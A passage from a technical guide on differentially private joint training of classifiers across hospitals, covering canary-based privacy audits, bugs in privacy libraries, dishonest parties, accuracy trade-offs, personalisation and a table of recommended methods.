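4. In the remaining runs, the detection rate is the share of classifiers trained with the canary that score above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the same share among those trained without it.

Suppose the detection rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If we ignore δ and sampling error, ε is at least ln(0.60/0.05) = ln 12, or about 2.5, so a program that claims ε = 0.5 has failed the test.

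Both rates are estimates, so the auditor has to allow for chance. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes doing this with Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to bound a proportion. If the rates come from 100 runs with the canary and 100 without, the true detection rate could be as low as 49.7% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 11.3%, which gives a lower bound on ε of 1.5 at 95% confidence. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the bound is 2.2. The number of runs also limits how high the bound can go. With 100 of each kind, the auditor can show only that ε is at least 3.3, even if the attack is never wrong.

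Reports differ in which figure they give. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software framework for audits, includes a method whose "empirical epsilon" is the upper end of a 95% interval. In the example with 200 runs, an upper end calculated from the same intervals is 3.7. The upper end is a cautious estimate of how well the attack works, but only the lower end can disprove a privacy claim.

An audit can expose a large fault but can hardly confirm a small ε. In the running example, the noise is 0.0042 over 100 rounds. Even an attacker who sees every noisy gradient and knows all the other records can detect the worst-case record only 6.1% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate, and telling 6.1% from 5% takes thousands of runs. With the noise in Jayaraman and colleagues' published table, which is about seven times smaller, the detection rate would be 17%. A thousand runs with the record and a thousand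 without it would be enough to show that ε is at least about 0.8, above the stated 0.5. A logistic regression of this size trains in seconds, so the hospitals can run such a test on artificial records.

### Auditing in a single run

Training a large neural network hundreds of times takes too much compute. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) instead uses many canaries in a single run. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once, and then guesses which canaries were in the data. The auditor may skip canaries when unsure.

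Under pure ε-differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 62% for ε = 0.5. Steinke and colleagues prove that, because the coin tosses are independent, many canaries in one run are nearly as informative as the same number of separate runs, as long as δ is small. An auditor who gets 71 of 100 guesses right can reject ε = 0.5 at 95% confidence. With 75 right, the lower bound on ε is about 0.7.

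When tested on CIFAR-10 with access to the weights after every step, the method gave a lower bound of 1.8 on ε for a network with a proved upper bound of 4. The canaries lowered the network's accuracy by less than 5%.

The true ε could be anywhere between 1.8 and 4. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* reports that when a model trains on one record or none, audits come close to the proved ε, so the proved value is nearly exact in the worst case. Single-run audits give valid bounds, but *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that for some algorithms these bounds do not seem to approach the true ε.

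The measured ε also depends on the strength of the attack. In *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), a better attack raised the lower bound by up to three times in some cases. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gains precision by using the canaries' numerical scores throughout training instead of yes-or-no guesses, but it assumes that the total scores follow a normal distribution, which it proves only in the limit. A low measured ε may therefore reflect a weak test and is not a substitute for the proved one.

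Good canaries are unusual but still resemble real data. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues generate them with a language model, using settings that make its text less predictable (*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, 2026). Because the canaries are fictional, auditors can read them freely. Auditors can also insert a canary several times to test how well training protects a secret that several records share. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding canaries to the run that produces the final model, so the audit covers the model people will use. Hospitals could add fictional patient records in the same way.

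### Audits built for joint training

In joint training, the auditor cannot inspect the other parties' records and may have only one chance to train. In *CANIFE*, Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock (2022) craft canaries whose updates stand out from those of honest parties, and use them to measure the privacy loss of each round. In realistic settings, the ε they measured per round was four to five times lower than the theoretical bound.

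*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that doesn't need specially crafted inputs. The test adds artificial parties that send updates in random directions, then measures the cosine of the angle between each direction and the final model. For a random direction that no party sent, the cosine varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of weights in the model. This is 0.01 for a model with 10,000 weights. If the cosines for the artificial parties have the same spread but average 0.02, the two distributions are two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an ε of about 11 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

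The estimates were far lower when the attacker saw only the final model instead of every intermediate one. But they are not proved lower bounds, and they apply to all of a party's records together unless the auditor adapts the method to single records. The method also suits the running example poorly, because random directions overlap too much with only 20 weights, and a few artificial parties would noticeably disturb training among only 100 real ones.

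An audit also has to preserve random sampling. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which tests the protection of a user's whole data, includes a canary user only with probability q. If q is 0.1 and the canary is eligible for one round, even an attacker who always recognises its contribution can detect it only 14.5% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. Forcing the canary into every round would test a different guarantee.

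### Faults in published software

Testing a program's parts can be quicker than attacking its output. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a program on one dataset and record the result of every noisy step. They then run it on a neighbouring dataset, making each noisy step return the recorded result. Anything outside those steps that still differs between the runs must depend on the private data without the protection of noise. They also compare the inputs to each noisy step across the two runs. If the difference exceeds the declared sensitivity, the noise is too small.

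They audited 12 open-source libraries and report 13 privacy violations. Several concern the kinds of training described here:

- Diffprivlib's logistic regression reads the list of classes from the records. If only one patient has a rare diagnosis, the presence of that class reveals the patient.
- A routine that SmartNoise uses for logistic regression limits extreme values, but then computes its result from the original data, so one outlier can have an unlimited effect.
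- Opacus, a library for noisy gradient descent, uses the exact number of records to set the expected batch size. This breaks a guarantee under add-or-remove, but not under replacement, where the number of records is public.

Missing and infinite values caused problems in many libraries. Programs often store a missing measurement as NaN, "not a number". Comparisons with NaN are usually false, so the value can pass a clipping check unchanged and spread to the output. Hospital records have many gaps, so the parties should fill or remove them before training and test what happens if any remain.

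Cebere and colleagues found no violations in several other libraries, including Jax Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy. They stress that passing the audit does not prove privacy, because it covered only the datasets and program paths they tried. It also covered only Python programs running on one machine, so the secure sums, noise shares and dropout handling that joint training adds still need separate tests.

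### Dishonest parties and hidden updates

Even a program without bugs protects only against what its privacy guarantee covers. An audit with single canaries will not detect whether the classifier reveals a trait shared by all of one hospital's patients. The guarantee also does not stop a party from submitting false records or harmful updates.

Clipping limits the damage somewhat. In the running example, a hospital that replaces its 500 clipped gradients with false ones can change the average gradient by 0.02. With λ = 0.01, this can move the best weights by up to 2, while the privacy noise can move them by at most 0.26. If the hospital skips the clipping, the damage has no limit.

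Robust aggregation reduces the influence of extreme updates. One version, the trimmed mean, sorts the parties' values for each weight, discards the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* tested the trimmed mean on artificial data with 20 parties, five of which reversed and doubled their updates. F1 measures how well the classifier finds the rarer class, and a perfect score is 1.

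| Training | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No dishonest parties, no noise | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Attack, plain average | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Attack, noise only | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Attack, trimmed mean only | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Attack, noise and trimmed mean | 65.1% | 0.119 |

About 70% of the examples belonged to the more common class, so three of the four classifiers under attack were less accurate than one that always predicts that class. Noise spreads out the honest updates, which makes them harder to tell from false ones, and the noise here was light. The paper's approximate formula gives an ε of about 9, but it assumes that each party joins only one round in 20, while all 20 parties joined every round. The rules for zero-concentrated differential privacy give an ε above 900 against the server. Noise strong enough for a meaningful guarantee would interfere much more.

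Trimming also requires someone to see the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) adds a check on the server's total. A notary publishes random multipliers, and each hospital multiplies its hidden values by them and sends the notary the sum. The hospitals then apply the same multipliers to the server's total and compare the result with the combined sums. With multipliers 2 and 3, a hospital with values (1, 4) sends 14 and one with (2, 1) sends 7, for a combined 21. The correct total (3, 5) gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 21, which matches. If the server reports (4, 5), the result is 23 and the hospitals notice. But if the server knows the multipliers before it reports the total, it can choose a false total that passes, such as (6, 3).

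The check does not show whether (1, 4) was an honest value, and Rajabi and Toorani do not claim to protect against poisoned updates or inference from the final model. Zero-knowledge proofs let a party show that it followed a procedure without revealing its data. In principle, they could confirm that each hospital clipped its gradients and added its noise, but not that its records came from real patients.

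The hospitals could compromise by forming ten groups of ten, computing a secure sum in each, and comparing the group totals. Each total would then need the full noise to protect it, which makes the noise in the overall sum about 3.2 times as large. One dishonest hospital could also cause the group to discard the contributions of nine honest ones.

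## Choosing a method: accuracy, cost, uneven data and practice

A hospital considering joining the other 99 should first train a classifier on its own 500 records and measure how well it predicts. If that classifier never leaves the hospital, it needs no noise, because patients already trust the hospital with their records. Joint training is worthwhile only if the shared classifier predicts better despite its noise.

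### What a hospital can achieve alone

A rough calculation shows when joining pays in the running example. Suppose that all hospitals treat similar patients and that each record has d = 20 measurements. Suppose also that the records add as much curvature to J as they can, 1/4 in total, spread evenly over the weights. Each weight then gets h = 0.0125 from the records and λ = 0.01 from the penalty. Training on n records instead of unlimited data raises the expected value of J by about

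d · h / (2n(h + λ)) = 5.6/n

and vector noise of scale s on the finished weights raises it by about

d(d + 1)(h + λ)s²/2 = 4.7s²

For comparison, J is 0.69 when all the weights are zero. The table uses the same approximation for the other methods, at ε = 0.5.

| Arrangement | Loss from few records | Loss from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital alone, no noise | 0.011 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Each hospital perturbs its finished weights, then all average | 0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
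| Each hospital perturbs its objective, then all average | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Secure averaging, one draw of noise | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| Noisy gradients, 100 rounds, one draw per round | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| One perturbed objective, minimised under encryption | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

If each hospital adds noise to its own weights, the shared classifier is worse than the one a hospital can train alone. By these formulas, sharing improves accuracy only when the group holds more than about 136,000 records, however many hospitals share them. With secure averaging and a single draw of noise, about 18 hospitals with 500 records each are enough. Perturbing each hospital's objective is estimated to be slightly more accurate than training alone, but the estimate leaves out the bias that this method causes in small datasets.

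Joining is less attractive when each record has more measurements. With 200 measurements per record, a hospital training alone loses about 0.022, while secure averaging loses 0.014 to vector noise. With Gaussian noise, which requires a δ above zero, the loss is only 0.002.

The baseline is different for a hospital that wants to publish its classifier or let outsiders query it, because it must then add noise to protect its own 500 records. That noise would raise J by about 3 and make the classifier useless, so almost any joint method with a single draw of noise is better.

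A test on held-back records will often be too small to show which of two classifiers is more accurate. If a hospital sets aside 100 records and its classifier is 80% accurate, the standard error of the measured accuracy is four percentage points. Scoring both classifiers on the same patients and counting only the cases where they disagree gives a more precise comparison.

### The 2018 comparison

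Jayaraman and colleagues ran what is still the broadest head-to-head test of methods for joint training. They trained logistic regression to detect denial-of-service attacks, using 50,000 records from KDDCup99 for training and another 20,000 for testing. They split the training records evenly among 100, 1,000 or 50,000 parties; with 50,000 parties, each held one record. They set ε = 0.5, δ = 0.001 and λ = 0.001, and ran up to 1,500 rounds of gradient descent.

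With 1,000 parties, the seven methods ranked roughly as follows:

| Rank | Method | Where the noise enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noisy gradients with a secure sum | Once per round, inside the protocol |
| 2 | Rajkumar and Agarwal's gradient descent | In each party's messages, with ε = 0.5 for every round |
| 3 | Secure averaging of local classifiers | Once, after averaging |
| 4 | Noisy gradients without a secure sum | In each party's gradients |
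| 5 | Averaging after objective perturbation | In each party's objective |
| 6 | Averaging after output perturbation | In each party's finished weights |
| 7 | Pathak and colleagues' averaging | Once, sized for the smallest party alone |

Jayaraman and colleagues give figures only for the best methods. The rest of the ranking is based on the positions of the labels on their plots, so adjacent methods in the table could be in the wrong order. Noisy gradients with a secure sum came within about 0.0001 of the accuracy of ordinary training on the pooled records after fewer than 200 rounds, a difference of a few connections among the 20,000 in the test set. Secure averaging had a similar accuracy gap, and the gaps for the methods ranked 4 to 7 were orders of magnitude larger.

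The noise formulas explain much of this. With 50 records per party and λ = 0.001, the noise on the averaged weights has scale 80 under Pathak and colleagues' rule. The scale is about 2.5 if each party perturbs its own weights, and 0.08 if noise is added once, after averaging.

The ranking is therefore good evidence that adding noise once, to the combined result, matters more than the choice between averaging and gradient descent. It is weaker evidence for which of the top methods a hospital should use. Attacks in this dataset are easy to spot, and Chaudhuri and colleagues reached an error of 0.2% on it without privacy. Splitting the data evenly among the parties also hides the problems that small or unusual parties cause. The published noise table omits a factor for gradient methods, which may have made their results look better than they should.

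The comparison also doesn't include a party training alone as a baseline. The task is so easy that a party with 500 records might have come close to the pooled result by itself and gained little by joining. On the harder task of predicting donations, averaging did worse than gradient descent.

### What the cryptography costs

At the speeds Capano and colleagues measured for a small neural network, 100 training steps would take about 25 seconds with noise from shares, five minutes with noise drawn inside a protocol, and 34 hours if two servers did everything under encryption.

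Clipping is the main reason encrypted training with differential privacy is so slow, taking more than half the time of each step. Without differential privacy, the two servers can process 128 records together and finish a step in 6.5 seconds. With it, they must clip each record's gradient separately, which makes a step about 190 times slower. Hospitals can avoid much of this work by extracting features from their images first, so the servers only have to train a logistic regression. Capano and colleagues cite a system that became a hundred times faster this way and was as accurate as a small neural network.

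A group that wants protection against servers that cheat can save a lot of time by finding a third independent server. On a slow network, three servers, at most one of them dishonest, took 18.6 seconds to draw Gaussian noise when they all followed the protocol, and 18.8 seconds with protection against cheating. A two-server protocol that protects each server against the other took 107 seconds.

Training under encryption, the slow method, was also the most accurate. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, it reached 82.7% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 78.0% when the parties computed their own gradients and a protocol drew the noise. Without privacy the two approaches differed by 0.6 percentage points, so most of the gap came from how noise affects joint training. On handwritten digits, about half of the gap remained without noise.

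### How far to trust a published gain

Papers often report that one method beats another by a percentage point or two. Bao and Bindschaedler measured how much of such a difference can be luck by training the same private network 500 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random numbers. At ε = 1, its accuracy ranged from 40.2% to 45.7%. When they started from a pretrained network, accuracy ranged only from 97.5% to 98.1%.

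They then simulated a dishonest researcher who runs one method ten times, reports the best three runs as a "new" method, and compares them with three ordinary runs of the same method. At ε = 1, the "new" method appeared better in 397 of 1,000 trials under the common check of whether the averages differ by more than their standard deviations. A paired t-test, which compares matched runs, gave the same false result in 186 trials.

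Some real improvements also nearly disappear at strict privacy levels. Averaging each image's gradient over several altered copies of the image raised accuracy from 71.7% to 77.8% at ε = 8, but only from 32.2% to 32.4% at ε = 0.1. These figures come from Bao and Bindschaedler's study of image classifiers trained in one place, so they do not carry over directly to joint training on hospital records. Still, good results at ε = 8 give a group aiming for ε = 0.5 little reason to adopt a method.

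The hospitals also cannot train with several random seeds and keep the best classifier without counting the extra runs against the privacy budget. If an attacker knows or can reproduce how they chose the seed, the noise is no longer random enough for the privacy proof to hold.

### Small parties and weighting by size

If one of the 100 hospitals is a clinic with only 50 records, weighting the parties by size avoids the tenfold increase in noise that equal weights would require.

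Kang, Liu and Wang (2019), in *Weighted Distributed Differential Privacy ERM*, apply such weights to classifiers that the parties train with noisy gradients. A compromise is to weight by the square root of the size:

| Weighting | Clinic's share of the result | Influence of a clinic patient, relative to others | Noise, relative to weighting by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every party equal | 1.0% | 10 | 9.9 |
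| Square root of size | 0.32% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| By size | 0.10% | 1 | 1 |

Weighting parties by size gives every patient equal weight, which is one sense of fairness, and it is usually the right choice for a classifier that serves everyone. But a small clinic then has almost no influence on the classifier. If that clinic is the only party in a rural area, the classifier may fit its patients poorly.

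Kang and colleagues report large gains over the 2018 gradient method, especially with uneven data. Part of the gain may come from adding too little noise. Each party adds its own noise, and the weighted average of 100 independent draws has a standard deviation about ten times smaller than a single draw. Their proof assumes that the average is as noisy as a single draw. To meet this assumption, party j must draw noise with variance σ²N/nⱼ, where σ² is the variance required in the average, nⱼ is the party's number of records and N is the total. The proof also assumes that all gradients are evaluated at the same model weights, although the parties' weights drift apart during local training.

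### When patients differ between hospitals

A shared classifier fits the average patient of the whole group. Suppose that, with unlimited data, one hospital's best weights would lie at a distance r from the shared ones. Using the shared classifier then costs that hospital about

(h + λ)r²/2 = 0.011r²

At r = 1 this equals the 0.011 that the hospital loses by training alone on 500 records. A hospital with more unusual patients than that does better training alone, even if the shared classifier has no noise.

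The hospital does not have to choose one or the other. It can use a personalised classifier with weights

a · (own weights) + (1 − a) · (shared weights)

The best value of a is r²/(r² + v), where v is the average squared error in the hospital's own weights, here about 1. At r = 1 the best mixture is half and half, and the loss falls to 0.0056, half that of either classifier alone. At r = 3 the best mixture is 90% the hospital's own weights, and the loss is only about 10% lower than if the hospital trained alone.

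As long as the mixture stays in the hospital, the hospital's own part needs no noise. The hospital can also choose the value of a by testing several on its own patients, without reducing anyone's privacy. The shared part is already private, so mixing it with other weights does not weaken the guarantee for other hospitals' patients.

Ziyu Liu and colleagues studied a stricter setting in 2022, where each hospital sets its own record-level privacy target and adds noise during its own training. They found that a simple form of personalisation worked well. Each hospital trains its own classifier with a penalty (μ/2)‖wⱼ − w̄‖², which pulls its weights wⱼ towards the group's average w̄. At μ = 0 every hospital trains alone, and with a very large μ they all share one classifier.

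The stronger the privacy requirement, the more the hospitals gained from training together, because averaging cancels part of their noise. The formula for a gives the same result. If a hospital adds output noise of scale 0.8 to its own weights, v rises from 1 to about 270. At r = 1, its own weights should then make up less than half a percent of the mixture. A shared classifier is therefore favoured when every hospital must protect its own messages, while personalisation is most useful when the noise is small or patients differ greatly between hospitals.

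### Rare diagnoses and minority groups

Even a good mixture cannot recover a pattern hidden by the noise. In the running example, the noise in the summed gradients has a standard deviation of 210 per coordinate in each round. Suppose k patients share a rare diagnosis and their gradients point in the same direction. Over 100 rounds, they contribute at most 100 × k in that direction, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 2,100. Ten patients are therefore too few to detect, and well over 20 are needed. Better engineering can lower this number somewhat, but a guarantee that hides each patient will also hide most of what very small groups have in common.

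If most of those ten patients go to one hospital, that hospital can still learn from their records by training its own classifier. Hospitals should therefore compare their own classifiers with the shared one separately for each diagnosis and patient group, since the shared one may be more accurate overall but less accurate where mistakes matter most.

Only five of the 74 medical studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed examined how differential privacy affects groups such as women or older patients. The results varied by task. In a classifier of speech disorders, the noise harmed some age groups more than others. Most of the five studies looked at one attribute at a time, so they would miss harm to older women that doesn't affect women or older people in general.

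### Accuracy in medical studies

The same review shows how much the cost of privacy varies between medical tasks. AUC is the area under the ROC curve.

| Data | Measure | No privacy | Strict privacy | Looser privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | AUC | 99.7% | 92% at ε = 0.5 | 99.3% at ε = 8 |
| Pathological speech | Accuracy | 99.1% | 88.3% at ε = 0.9 | 95.3% at ε = 7.5 |
| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69.1% | 43% at ε = 3 | 61.2% at ε = 10 |
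| Tabular patient data | AUC | 98% | 70% at ε = 1 | 92% at ε = 10 |

The study of tabular data is closest to the running example, and its loss of accuracy at ε = 1 is severe. But it added up privacy loss with basic composition, which requires far more noise than necessary when there are many releases. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that every study report its accuracy without privacy and at several values of ε, along with δ and the accounting method. Studies of joint training should also report the accuracy each party reaches alone.

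### What happens in practice

*Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who work on joint training between organisations, mostly in healthcare and finance. Eleven worked at organisations with a system in production. The paper compares the problems the interviewees described with those in the 200 most cited papers on the subject. The cited papers concentrate on communication overhead and differences between the parties' data, while the interviewees talked more about persuading organisations to take part, meeting legal requirements and finding a platform to run the training.

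Many projects stall before anyone trains a classifier. One interviewee said that many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets, and another described two parties using different names for the same field. Organisations expect the joint classifier to outperform their own, and often want it to match one trained on pooled records. They usually cannot check whether it matches, because the law prevents them from pooling their records to train that classifier.

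The parties worried less about differences in patient mix than about how many records each held. Those with many records felt that those with few would gain more than they contributed. Some groups therefore ask every party to contribute a similar amount of data. This also avoids the noise problem of small parties, but it excludes the clinics with the most to gain.

Every deployment that Kuo and colleagues learned of had one trusted coordinator, and all the projects worked under legal contracts. Some interviewees were working on differential privacy or encryption, while others considered them unnecessary for their purposes. A contract gives a hospital a remedy if another party misuses the hospital's updates, but it doesn't prevent an outsider who receives the finished classifier from testing whether a certain patient's record was in the training data.

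The trusted coordinator is a reason to use differential privacy, because it can add noise once to the combined result, with no cryptography beyond ordinary encrypted connections. In the running example, the noise raises the loss by just 0.0003, and in return the hospitals get a privacy guarantee against anyone who sees only the result.

One interviewee said that testing different values of ε and the clipping bound would give the organisation confidence. The group should run these tests on public or artificial data, which uses no privacy budget. Kuo and colleagues report that several prototypes used only public data, because the projects were at an early stage and the data owners did not cooperate. In other projects, the owners were willing to generate artificial data.

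The interviews cover a small sample of people who agreed to talk, so they show which obstacles exist but not how common each one is. Given what they reported, a buyer cannot assume that a jointly trained model in production has any added noise.

Capano and colleagues name two large deployments that combine secure aggregation with differential privacy, both described by their companies in 2023. Google trains the next-word suggestion model for its Gboard keyboard, and the noise protects the trained model. Apple learns which scenes people photograph most often, to improve the photo collections on their phones, and the noise protects counts of popular scenes rather than a trained classifier. Both systems run on very large numbers of phones, where party-level privacy needs little noise, so neither is evidence that the same approach would work for a hundred hospitals.

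### Which method fits which group

The table assumes a target near ε = 0.5 and classifiers with 20 to a few hundred weights, except where it mentions neural networks. "Combined noise" means noise added to the combined result by a trusted coordinator, noise shares or a secure protocol. The table omits selective parameter sharing because it is not the preferred privacy method for any combination. A hospital with unusual patients can mix its own classifier with any shared classifier of the same form.

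| Parties | Trust | Model | Auxiliary data | Rounds affordable | Unit of privacy | Method favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 18, with 500 records each | Any | Any | None | Any | Record | Each party trains alone and keeps its classifier |
| About 100 | Combined noise | Logistic regression | None | One | Record | Average the local classifiers, weighted by size |
| About 100, with different patients or very few records each | Combined noise | Logistic regression | None | 100 or more | Record | Noisy gradient descent |
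| Any number with enough records in total | One organisation may hold all records, or servers that do not collude train under encryption | Logistic regression | None | One upload of records | Record | Objective perturbation on all records |
| Any number, with several hundred thousand records in total | Patients trust only their own hospital | Logistic regression | None | One | Record | Each party perturbs its own objective, then all average |
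| About 100 | Combined noise | Neural network | A public pretrained network | 100 or more | Record | Noisy gradient descent on the last layer |
| 1,000 or more | Secure vote count | Any mixture of types | Unlabelled examples similar to the private ones | One, plus the votes | Party | Noisy voting, then a new classifier |
| Hundreds of thousands of phones | Combined noise | Neural network | Helpful but not essential | Hundreds or more | Party | Federated averaging with clipped updates |
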